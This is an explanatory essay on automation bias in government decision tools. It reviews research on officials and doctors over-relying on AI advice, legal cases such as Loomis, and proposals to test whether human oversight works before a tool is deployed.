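# Testing government AI tools for automation bias before deployment

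## What automation bias is and why official decisions are exposed to it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other available information. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. It matters to governments because public bodies now use AI and statistical systems to score, flag, rank and summarise cases. They often defend this by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, but the strength of that defence depends on how well the official can notice when the system is wrong. The case for requiring public bodies to test that ability before they use a system depends a good deal on what automation bias is and what causes it.

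*Human vs Machine*, Thea Snow's essay for the British research foundation Nesta, describes an invented but realistic case. Molly, a social worker in a London borough, takes calls about children's welfare. Social workers in that job told Snow they have to get through 10 to 15 cases a day. A caller reports that a girl has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. The software rates the girl as low risk. Molly has misgivings, but she goes with the rating and takes no further action.

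The software is a tool, meaning an AI or statistical system that gives an official a score, flag, ranking, recommendation, summary or draft. Molly is the official, the public employee (in a court, the judge) who makes or signs the decision. Her review of the rating, with the power to reject it, is human oversight. If the girl was in danger, Molly made a commission error, meaning a wrong decision that comes from following wrong advice. It counts as a commission error even though she decided to do nothing, because she relied on a rating the tool gave her. If the software had only raised alerts about dangerous cases, and Molly had closed the file because none appeared, she would have made an omission error, meaning a failure to act because the tool raised no alert.

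Both errors are forms of over-reliance, which means following the tool when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the tool when it is right. Snow illustrates this with a version of Molly who resents the software and never reads its briefing. In another version, the rating is again low, but the child's mother sounds severely disturbed on the phone and Molly escalates the case, which is what the designers of such tools hope an official will do. So whether it is good to agree with a tool or overrule it depends on whether the tool is right.

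Automation complacency, a close relative of automation bias, is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Molly shows bias when she knows about the bruises and defers to the rating anyway. She would show complacency if, after a year of sound ratings, she had stopped opening the notes on low-rated cases. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention links the two, which researchers had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, much as they do in Molly's working day.

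### Why a good tool is hard to check

The classic account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to monitor a system they installed because it does the job better than the operator can. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have since distinguished four difficulties in this arrangement: limited capacity to check, fading attention, attitudes shaped by the system's past reliability, and loss of skill.

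The most basic obstacle to checking a computer's decisions is capacity. A computer can take more factors into account than a person can, and faster, so nobody can follow its working in real time. An operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis a person could do even that if the computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough, and she called it "an impossible task". That is slightly too strong for officials. Molly cannot recompute a score that a model derived from thousands of past cases, but she can compare it with a phone call that was not part of the model's input.

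An official needs time to check a tool's output. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took effort. Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which this happened because the operator kept making the decisions and had to check the computer as well. An agency that buys a tool to save time therefore has a reason not to want thorough checking, even if its policies require it.

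Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance to argue that even people who are trying hard cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour figure probably does not apply to office work, where officials have to act on each case rather than watch a display. The point about logs applies fairly well, since an official can tick a box to confirm that she has reviewed a score without having thought about it.

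A run of good results also shapes people's attitudes toward a tool. The clearest numbers come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These effects are very large, though they come from a simulated product with an error rate that few real agencies would tolerate. And because every reader saw the same opening run of correct suggestions, the experiment cannot separate the effect of that run from the effect of having any suggestion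 at all.

Automation can also erode skills, though more slowly. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, because people retain this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether they were right. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. There is some recent evidence of this in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that endoscopists' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, so other changes may explain the drop. Public agencies face a similar risk with caseworkers who join after a tool is introduced and have never assessed a family without seeing a score.

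The four difficulties make each other worse. An official who has lost the skill to assess a case unaided is less able to check the tool, and so has more reason to trust it.

### Why reliability does not settle the matter

A more accurate tool is often safer, but its accuracy also makes the person checking it less careful. People watch an unreliable system closely because they expect it to fail, and a system that nearly always works gives them no such reason. The lecture slides *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019) quote Banks and colleagues as saying that automation is "most dangerous when it behaves in a consistent and reliable manner".

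Officials may catch fewer of a tool's errors when they trust it more, and this can cancel out an improvement in the tool's accuracy. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and officials catch a share *c* of those errors, wrong outputs get through in *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and wary officials catch 80% of its errors. Wrong outputs then get through in 4% of cases. If a better tool is wrong in only 5% of cases but trusting officials catch only 20% of its errors, the figure is still 4%.

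If the second tool were wrong in only 1% of cases, however, fewer errors would get through even if officials caught none of them, and some researchers conclude that high-stakes work requires tools about that accurate. But *c* depends on the officials, so nobody can work it out from the tool's accuracy figures. Officials also have difficulty learning from experience. At 12 cases a day, someone using a tool that errs once in a hundred cases meets an error about every eight working days, and may never find out that it was an error.

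The errors that remain can also do more damage. NASA slides on automation failure state that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides propose transparency as the remedy, which means showing operators enough of what the system is doing for them to keep track of the situation. This may work in a cockpit, but the evidence from medical decisions is less encouraging. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

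### What training can do

Parasuraman and Manzey were not optimistic about training, the usual response to automation bias. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that extended practice does not eliminate it. They thought teaching people how to divide their attention might help, but offered this more as a suggestion than a finding. Assigning two people to the job may not solve the problem either, since people who share a task tend to put less effort into it.

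A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. That is more training than most officials are likely to get. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases to see whether the doctors would catch them. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who saw unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken such a course, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

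Experience also seems to help only partly. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did much better than the beginners, but they still graded more than half of the images wrongly.

Changing what people see on the screen may reduce automation bias more. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases, three with planted errors. Half of them also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three other language models produced the rating, so the doctors were in effect using a second tool to decide when to doubt the first, which is useful as long as the models do not all make the same mistake.

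Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. An agency that expects its tool to cut training costs may instead have to spend more on training.

### Where the official stands

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common way of describing a person's position relative to an AI system. A person in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. Most government tools that come with a promise of human oversight put an official in the loop, at least on paper, but what the official is shown varies a lot.

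| Tool | What the official does | How a wrong output gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (child welfare, bail, parole) | Reads the score beside the file and decides | The score outweighs warning signs in the file |
| Fraud flag | Investigates the claims that the tool picks out | The official treats the flag as evidence, or nobody opens the unflagged claims |
| Face matching | Compares a photograph with the match that the tool proposes | The official accepts a lookalike |
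| Case summary from a language model | Reads the summary before the file, or in place of it | The summary omits a fact and the official never learns of it |
| Draft letter or decision from a language model | Edits and signs | A false statement survives the edit |

When a tool flags claims for possible fraud, officials review the flagged claims and hardly any of the rest. This can be a sensible design. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, designed a system that could accept simple claims automatically but sent all others to staff, so that only a person could decline a claim.

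A summary, unlike a risk score, replaces the file that a caseworker would otherwise read. She can still check it against the original, but then she has to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save her. Language models may also be more persuasive than a numerical score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that the fluency of their text adds to the risk of automation bias. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, which shares the concern, found no study that had tested it directly.

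There is better evidence about citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. In some cases, a doctor first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the model. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the doctors' own judgements of the sources, so this is an association and not proof of cause. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a drafting tool will be safe because it links to the file.

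Several features of official decisions make this worse. Caseworkers are short of time and work from incomplete information. They often get little feedback, since a wrongly closed case may never come back to the person who closed it. Unlike most people who use software, an official also has a legal duty to exercise for herself any discretion a statute gives her. *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* quotes the legal scholar Marion Oswald's warning that a public body whose staff rely unthinkingly on an algorithm could be unlawfully delegating the decision or unlawfully fettering its discretion, which means binding itself to a fixed rule where the law requires a judgement. On that view, Molly's deference could be a legal problem even when the rating was right.

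### A tool's accuracy and what officials do with it

To test a tool's accuracy, an agency runs it on cases with known outcomes and counts how often it is right. This test is necessary, but it leaves out the official who uses the tool. The public receives decisions that the official and the tool produce together, and the quality of those decisions, called joint performance, can be better or worse than the tool's performance alone.

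Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial that has become the standard example. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also reports that GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points above the unaided doctors. An accuracy test of GPT-4 would have predicted a large gain for the doctors who used it, but there was almost none. This is, if anything, the reverse of automation bias, but it shows the same gap between what a tool can do and what people do with it. Newer trials have found better results for doctors using AI. *AI Consilium* describes one from 2026 in which AI assistance improved doctors'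 diagnoses, although the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

An average can also hide the errors that matter here. In the dermatology study, assistance raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, a gain most agencies would welcome. With assistance, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues do not regard this as automation bias in the full sense, because doctors who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice in about 65% of cases. They still gave up the right answer in about a third of those cases.

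Nobody could have learned that from the model's accuracy score or the doctors' improved average. It required testing real users, recording what each of them thought before seeing the advice, and including enough cases in which the advice was wrong. Of these, an agency is most likely to leave out the cases with wrong advice, and without them an official who always defers to the tool gets a perfect score.

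## The case for testing before use, and the objections

Several researchers have concluded that an agency should have to find out whether its officials can catch a tool's errors before it uses the tool on anyone. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments justify using tools in serious decisions by pointing out that an official reviews the output.
2. Accuracy tests of the tool alone do not show how well officials carry out that review.
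3. Officials often carry it out badly.
4. People cannot opt out of decisions that the state makes about them.
5. Where people cannot opt out, whoever relies on a safeguard should have evidence that it works.
6. So an agency should show that its officials can oversee a tool before it adopts the tool.

Government differs from most other users of AI because the people affected cannot opt out. Someone who distrusts a bank's credit model can apply to another bank, but a parent cannot choose a different child protection service, and a defendant cannot move to a court that ignores risk scores.

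The most contestable step in the argument is the claim that a safeguard needs evidence. Agencies rely on many safeguards, such as supervision by managers, that nobody has tested in an experiment. But agencies cite human review to justify using a tool they know will sometimes be wrong, and if the review does not work, they lose that justification. The argument does not cover an agency that openly lets a tool decide on its own, because that agency is not relying on human review and would need some other defence.

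### What governments assume about human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world that require human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give guidance on it. It sorts them by the principle each one emphasises.

| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
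| Restricting decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Any nominal human role is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to override tools in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual components do not reliably help |

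All 20 documents on solely automated decisions are laws or proposed laws. Ten of the 14 that emphasise discretion concern American risk assessments in criminal justice or child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, a tool predicts how likely a child is to end up in care within two years. The county argued that the tool would have few, if any, unintended bad effects because staff were willing to use their discretion.

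Green's counts show how widely policymakers assume that a person will catch a tool's mistakes. They do not measure what the law requires, because he did not draw a random sample and his 41 documents include draft bills and vendors' manuals.

Green first argues that the evidence does not support this assumption. Rules against solely automated decisions do not affect the most controversial tools, since an official already makes the final decision in most of those cases. Some of these laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but they have to know about the right and have the means to use it, and the decision may already have harmed them. Policies that demand "meaningful" input generally require officials to understand the tool, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green replies that officials in high-stakes work usually have that authority already and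 often use it badly. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

The second criticism is that human oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable and shift the blame for their errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". Yet according to Green, the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use. In a milder case, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

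The evidence for the first criticism is more mixed than Green sometimes suggests. He cites a study in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of their tool's errors. This weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it strengthens the case for testing. If officials always failed to catch errors, agencies could stop relying on them without running a test. Because some officials succeed and others fail, an agency cannot know without testing whether its own staff will catch a tool's errors.

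Green therefore argues that regulators should presume human oversight does not work until the agency produces evidence that it does, from experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's case before the tool goes into use. In 2022 he found no policy that required agencies to evaluate officials and tools together before deployment. He also thinks his proposal would put responsibility in the right place, because leaders who adopt a tool without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be able to blame staff when oversight fails.

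### The Loomis case

Green's main example of misplaced faith in oversight is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The court held that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion in each case, and it required a list of known concerns about the tool to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

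Green sees a contradiction here. The court hoped scores would improve sentencing, but they can't do that without changing some sentences, and there is no point in having a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway. He makes a similar complaint about the warnings, since the court told judges both that the tool was useful because it was accurate and that it might be inaccurate or biased. He thinks the court should have examined the tool's quality and asked whether an algorithm should influence sentences at all.

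The charge of contradiction is a little unfair, because a court can find that a score made no difference to one defendant without holding that scores may never make a difference to anyone. Green's other complaint, that there is little evidence judges use the scores well, is harder to answer. The court's approval depended on judges doing so, because it would not let COMPAS determine sentences. Several American studies found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In 2010, the Indiana Supreme Court had likewise left trial judges to decide how much weight a risk score deserved.

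A test could have shown whether the warnings work, a question the Wisconsin court left open. Researchers could have given judges the same case files with the score alone, with the score and the warnings, or with neither, and compared the sentences. The answer is still uncertain, and Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) asked for more research on it in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*.

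### Placebos and the duty to decide

In a report for a project funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation, Gavaghan and colleagues share many of Green's doubts. They warn that guaranteeing a human in the loop could become a "regulatory placebo" that reassures the public without protecting it. They argue that a rule officials can satisfy by rubber-stamping the output may be worse than no rule, because without one people would at least know that nobody was checking.

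They also set out the legal basis for Marion Oswald's warning that officials who rely unthinkingly on an algorithm may be acting unlawfully. In New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom, when a statute gives a power to a particular minister or official, that person must exercise it personally unless the statute allows delegation expressly or by necessary implication. An official can delegate improperly without formally handing anything over, if she appears to consider the case but in fact approves another's advice without forming her own view. If she blindly follows a policy or protocol, she fetters her discretion.

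Officials can consult a tool because decision-makers have always been free to take advice, and a risk score is a form of advice. The problem arises when an official stops forming her own view, and research on complacency suggests that this is more likely when the tool is reliable. Gavaghan and colleagues conclude that a public body may need explicit authority from parliament to rely on such a tool, and that it should ask for this authority only if the tool is good enough that officials can safely defer to it.

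This gives agencies their own reason to test. If 95 out of 100 officials approve a recommendation that plainly contradicts the file, the agency learns that it may have a legal problem as well as a practical one. A test could not settle an individual challenge, though, because a court would want to know what the official did in that case. The argument also concerns powers that require discretion, and has much less force where the law fixes the answer, such as whether a claimant has lived in the country for long enough.

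### The proposal for mandatory trials

In February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed compulsory tests of human oversight for high-risk systems. The draft law already required a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before it goes into use. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim, wanted to add a test of whether people could judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. He cited the same Allegheny study that Green mentions in disagreeing with researchers who would abandon human oversight.

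Walter was more specific about the method in an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics. He argued that the AI Act should mandate randomised controlled trials to find out whether and how human oversight can succeed for each high-risk use. He began with the case of a self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for any operator to act. Walter objected that the draft law assumed designers would make effective oversight possible.

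The piece supports its case with "a new experiment" that it does not name. The description fits *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), and Walter cites an earlier version of that paper in his policy brief. The researchers recruited 1,565 people online to estimate the number of dots in 16 images, each with roughly 900 to 3,100 dots and a 60-second limit. Participants guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and then guessed again. The algorithm counted dots in three small areas and scaled up the result. In the main part of the study, it sampled only from the edges, where the dots were sparse, so its estimates were much too low.

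Participants who saw an explanation showing where the algorithm sampled followed its advice less, but their estimates did not improve. In the brief, Walter reports that the explanation helped more people recognise the bias, and concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. That seems right, and it applies to officials too. A caseworker may realise that a score is too low without knowing what it should have been.

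Other participants learned the true number of dots after each round. They also relied less on the algorithm, and their estimates did improve. The opinion piece leaves this out and says only that people failed to learn to disregard bad advice, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. The omission matters because an agency could try to provide feedback. Biermann and colleagues point out that the draft AI Act discussed training and explanation as aids to oversight, but not feedback. In another part of the study, which mixed good and bad advice, participants gave more weight to the good advice.

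The earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, had a more pessimistic emphasis. Its first finding, from 1,263 participants, was that people could not verify the algorithm's quality. Neither version shows how a government's caseworkers will behave, since the participants were online workers guessing at dots for small bonuses. The authors are also cautious about how far people followed the advice in absolute terms, because this depends heavily on the task. But the experiment does support Walter's view that the effect of oversight has to be measured, since an obvious remedy failed and another one worked.

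Walter is less clear about what should happen after a failed test. In the policy brief, he says that the law should limit or prohibit human oversight, which could mean letting the tool decide alone. In the opinion piece, he says that a system should not go into use in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. These rules conflict when an agency has a mediocre tool and inattentive officials. The opinion piece's rule fits government better, because the failure of oversight is a poor reason to give the tool more power. The policy brief's rule makes sense only if the tool has also proved better than the officials.

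Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, does not explicitly include such trials. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which include accuracy and robustness. The law therefore relies on people to deal with the errors that remain after developers have done what they can, and these may well be the hardest to spot.

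### When the tool is better than the official

If a tool makes better decisions than the official using it, she should usually defer to it, and training her to resist it would make decisions worse. In *R v Peta*, for example, New Zealand's Court of Appeal allowed an appeal against a supervision order partly because a person had miscalculated a risk score, and directed that courts should in future see only electronically scored results. Walter cites research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that if American judges had followed an algorithm's recommendations, they would have reduced incarceration considerably without making the public less safe.

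The report by Gavaghan and colleagues adopts a rule, supported by a growing number of human-factors experts, that agencies should not use a tool in high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human. The report reasons that complacency is no longer dangerous with such a tool, because it hardly matters if officials follow it without thinking. Four of the report's five authors, including John Zerilli, also wrote a separate paper on how people keep control of algorithms.

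The rule has an exception for tools that are obviously imperfect. Officials do not trust such a tool enough to become complacent, so it can be useful if it has information they lack or finds patterns in more records than anyone could read. The report gives predictions of reoffending as an example, though it urges great caution with them. As the tool improves, officials may start to defer to it before it is reliable enough to justify that, and no one may notice that the exception no longer applies.

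Zerilli and his co-authors also recommend splitting a decision into parts. The tool would handle only the parts it does almost perfectly, and the official would do the rest without reviewing the tool's work. New Zealand's accident compensation system comes close to this, since staff handle all but the simple claims.

The rule conflates two standards, "better than human" and "near-perfect", which can be far apart. In one of the report's own examples, software predicted the rulings of the US Supreme Court correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. Someone who always deferred to a tool like that would beat the experts and still be wrong in a quarter of cases. Complacency would still do harm if a careful reviewer could have caught some of those errors. AI systems have improved greatly since 2019, so many more tools probably meet the lower standard now, and the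 objection is stronger than it was then.

Even a tool that is better on average will miss things an official knows. In *Belcher*, another case about a supervision order, the Court of Appeal imagined an offender who became tetraplegic in an accident after his release. He would pose almost no risk, but a score based on his record would not change.

Despite these objections, an agency still needs a test, because it cannot know that a tool is better than its officials until it has compared them on the same cases. A test that scores the final decision, not how often officials disagree with the tool, gives them full credit for deferring when the tool is right. If their review adds nothing, the agency should stop presenting it as a safeguard and, where the law requires it, ask for the power to automate.

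### Mistakes without a tool

Officials made bad decisions before they had software. Green accepts that algorithms have made some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, and Gavaghan and colleagues mention research on decision fatigue in parole judges. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice and favouritism. It seems unfair to delay a new tool because it failed a test that was never applied to the existing system.

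A test should include a group of officials who work without the tool, so that it also measures the existing system. Walter says that in its simplest form, his test would compare the results of human oversight with what would have happened without any human intervention. That shows whether officials improve on the tool, but not whether the tool improves officials' decisions. Suppose the tool alone is right in 70% of cases, officials with the tool in 75% and officials without it in 80%. Oversight would pass Walter's test, yet the agency would do better without the tool.

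If officials do badly on their own, a tool may deserve approval even when they perform only modestly well with it. The agency should still consider other remedies because, as Green points out, rejecting an algorithm does not commit anyone to keeping things as they are. The agency also cannot assume that less discretion means less bias. Gavaghan and colleagues cite evidence, from a report for New Zealand's Ministry of Justice, that mandatory sentencing in South Australia fell most harshly on Aboriginal young people.

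### Delay and cost

If a tool can find children in danger, some of the children it would have found will come to harm while the agency tests it. Advocates of testing tend to say little about this harm. Its extent depends on the test. Biermann and colleagues ran all their sessions within a month, and participants took about 14 minutes and earned $2.33 on average, or roughly $3,650 in total. A trial with real caseworkers and realistic files would cost far more and take longer, but it would not have to take ten years, as a drug trial can.

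The delay also has to be weighed against how long tools stay in use. Gavaghan and colleagues mention a system in Washington, D.C., that went into use in 2004 and wasn't successfully challenged in court for 14 years. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributed this to a long-held assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system.

Some tools need less scrutiny than others. New Zealand's hazardous substances law exempts substances below a minimum level of hazard and requires approval for the rest, and Gavaghan and colleagues suggest that a similar threshold might work for algorithms. A tool that sorts post could then skip the trial, but one that helps decide whether to remove a child from their family would still need it. They would also apply the check to new uses of an existing tool, since an agency can easily put a harmless system to a more dangerous use.

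Delay is a more serious problem with language models because they change so quickly. A result for one version may not hold for the next, and an agency that had to repeat a full trial after every update might never finish. A shorter test after each update would help, but it would probably be less informative than the full trial.

Another objection is that testing treats people as experimental subjects. The Allegheny tool's developers first intended it for New Zealand, but Anne Tolley, then the minister for social development, refused to allow a trial and said that children were not "lab rats". That is a reasonable objection to trying an unproven score on real families, but it does not apply to a test on invented or closed cases, where no child's safety depends on the result. If an agency skips that test, the tool is still tried for the first time on real families.

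### Agencies without enough staff

Some agencies may lack the staff to review a tool's output. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after budget cuts. According to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, he wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff. He would run them without a human in the loop only if they had minimal privileges and the department had a sound risk-management framework, with continuous monitoring of its networks.

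Rojas was talking about IT and security, not about decisions on benefits or food assistance, so his remark was not a plan to remove caseworkers from decisions about people. A security agent with few privileges can do limited damage, and staff may be able to reverse it. Officials at the same event also disagreed, and Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

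Still, the same shortage could easily affect caseworkers, which would be more a reason to doubt the tool than to skip the test. An agency that cannot afford reviewers cannot tell the public that they make its tool safe. An agency is probably more likely to keep reviewers formally in place but give each of them too many cases. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a 2026 FedScoop opinion piece, describes reviewers who satisfy the formal requirement but lack the time, information, expertise or support to challenge the system.

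A test can expose automation bias only if officials work at their normal pace. If they get an hour for each case in the test but five minutes in the office, a good result means very little. Testing also needs staff, which is difficult for an agency that has just lost some. But a test takes a short period of time from a sample of officials, while proper review takes time in every case for as long as the tool is in use.

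### Checking after launch instead

An agency could skip the test and monitor the tool after launch instead. Monitoring shows how officials use the tool under their actual workloads, and it can detect changes that no earlier test could. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms shifts over time, and Gavaghan and colleagues note that harmful effects may take months or years to appear. But both would require an assessment before launch as well as checks afterward.

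One reason not to rely on monitoring alone is that the data an agency collects in normal use are hard to interpret. An example is the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the tool's advice. If the rate is 2%, officials may be deferring to the tool blindly, or the tool may be right 98% of the time. A high rate is no more informative. The studies Green cites suggest that judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants often made the outcome worse, even though they were exercising independent judgement.

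The agency can tell these situations apart only if it knows the right answer, and in live casework it often does not. In a test, researchers choose the cases, so they know which outputs are wrong and can see who follows them.

Monitoring also finds a problem only after the tool has affected people, who may not know that a tool was involved. That may be acceptable for small decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the order in which staff open routine applications. It is much harder to justify for decisions to detain someone or remove a child.

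### Tools that should not be used at all

Green raises a problem that also applies to his own proposal. Even officials who caught every error could not prevent the harm done by a tool that violates human rights, expands surveillance or entrenches inequality. Better oversight could make things worse, because critics would find it harder to argue against a tool with effective quality control. A successful test could have the same effect, because an agency that used to say only that a human makes the final decision could now also claim to have proved that the human decides well.

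His answer is to ask whether a tool is acceptable before asking whether officials can oversee it. He would rule out some uses whatever the test results, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, he would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, and only then test people with it. Where to draw such lines is a political question. Before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to set limits on five kinds of AI, including predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice. The proposal banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of those the organisations had listed, classing them as high-risk.

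The order of the two questions would not stop an agency from advertising a pass as a general endorsement, but the agency could at least be required to publish what the test measured alongside the result. A police force might show that its officers reject nearly every false face match. That would be worth knowing, but it would not answer people who object to the police scanning their faces at all.

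## What studies of officials have found

People who argue for testing assume that officials often fail to catch a tool's errors, but much of the evidence comes from studies of doctors. Fewer researchers have studied caseworkers, police officers and judges, and their results are mixed. Call screeners in Pennsylvania caught many of a child welfare tool's wrong scores. When police in London acted on a computer's face matches, they stopped more wrong people than right ones. In an experiment, Dutch civil servants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

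### A software fault in Allegheny County

A fault in a child welfare tool made possible the most informative study of officials doing their real jobs. Allegheny County gave the tool, which Green discusses, to its call screeners in August 2016. It uses administrative records to score each call from 1 to 20, and the screener decides whether to send someone to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been receiving wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's actual history, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high. The county was open about the problem, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to see whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

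Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including some from before the tool's launch. They left out calls that the county had to investigate by law, such as reports of bodily injury, because screeners had no choice about those. Molly's call about a girl with bruises might well have been one of the excluded calls.

The screeners did pay attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after they started using it, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. The tool also marked a call as a "mandatory" investigation if a child's risk score for ending up in care was 18 or more, though a screener could still close the call with a supervisor's approval. Among calls that qualified for this flag, the share that screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

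Screeners did not follow the tool blindly, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was right. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They also investigated calls that deserved the mandatory flag at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The decisions of the social workers who then visited the families give these choices some support. In the same 11-to-15 band, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

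Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the top band, they seem to have hardly noticed inflated scores. This may have been partly deliberate, since a missed case of abuse is worse than an unnecessary visit, and closing a flagged call meant asking a supervisor. But an investigation is serious for a family, and human oversight is partly meant to prevent needless ones.

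De-Arteaga and colleagues take their results as a warning against full automation, which seems fair. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown had it worked properly, so the errors the screeners resisted came from a software fault. The study does not show whether screeners would also catch a case in which the tool worked as designed but still gave a misleading score for the family, which will happen with any predictive tool.

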